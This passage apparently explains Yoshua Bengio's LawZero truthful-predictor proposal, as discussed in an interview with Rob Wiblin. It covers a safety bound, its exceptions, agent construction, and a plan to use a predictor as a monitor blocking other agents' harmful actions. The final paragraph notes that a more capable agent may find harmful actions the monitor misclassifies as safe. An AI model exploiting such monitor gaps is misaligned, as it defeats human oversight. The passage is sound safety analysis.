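R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and the bound is only as reliable as those arguments.

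The guarantee also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse correct answers, or interactions between several such predictors, which make self-fulfilling forecasts so hard to avoid. The program that would sort the data exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone still has to test whether the model can tell truth from common opinion in subjects with few verified facts, which is most of them. They also accept that the model might represent things it can't put into words, which users couldn't ask about.

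Another objection is that a truthful predictor is easy to turn into an agent. In the interview, Rob Wiblin says someone could ask it whether each possible action would achieve a goal and then take the most promising one. Bengio agrees and plans to build agents this way, with the predictor also estimating whether each action is safe. A clever enough search might find the rare actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, so Bengio wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

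Money and time may be the most immediate obstacles. Wiblin reports that training a full-scale version from scratch would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million. Bengio's nearer-term goal is to use a predictor as a check on other companies' agents, blocking actions that it predicts would cause harm. This check can fail if the agent is much more capable than the predictor, because the agent may find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly classifies as safe.
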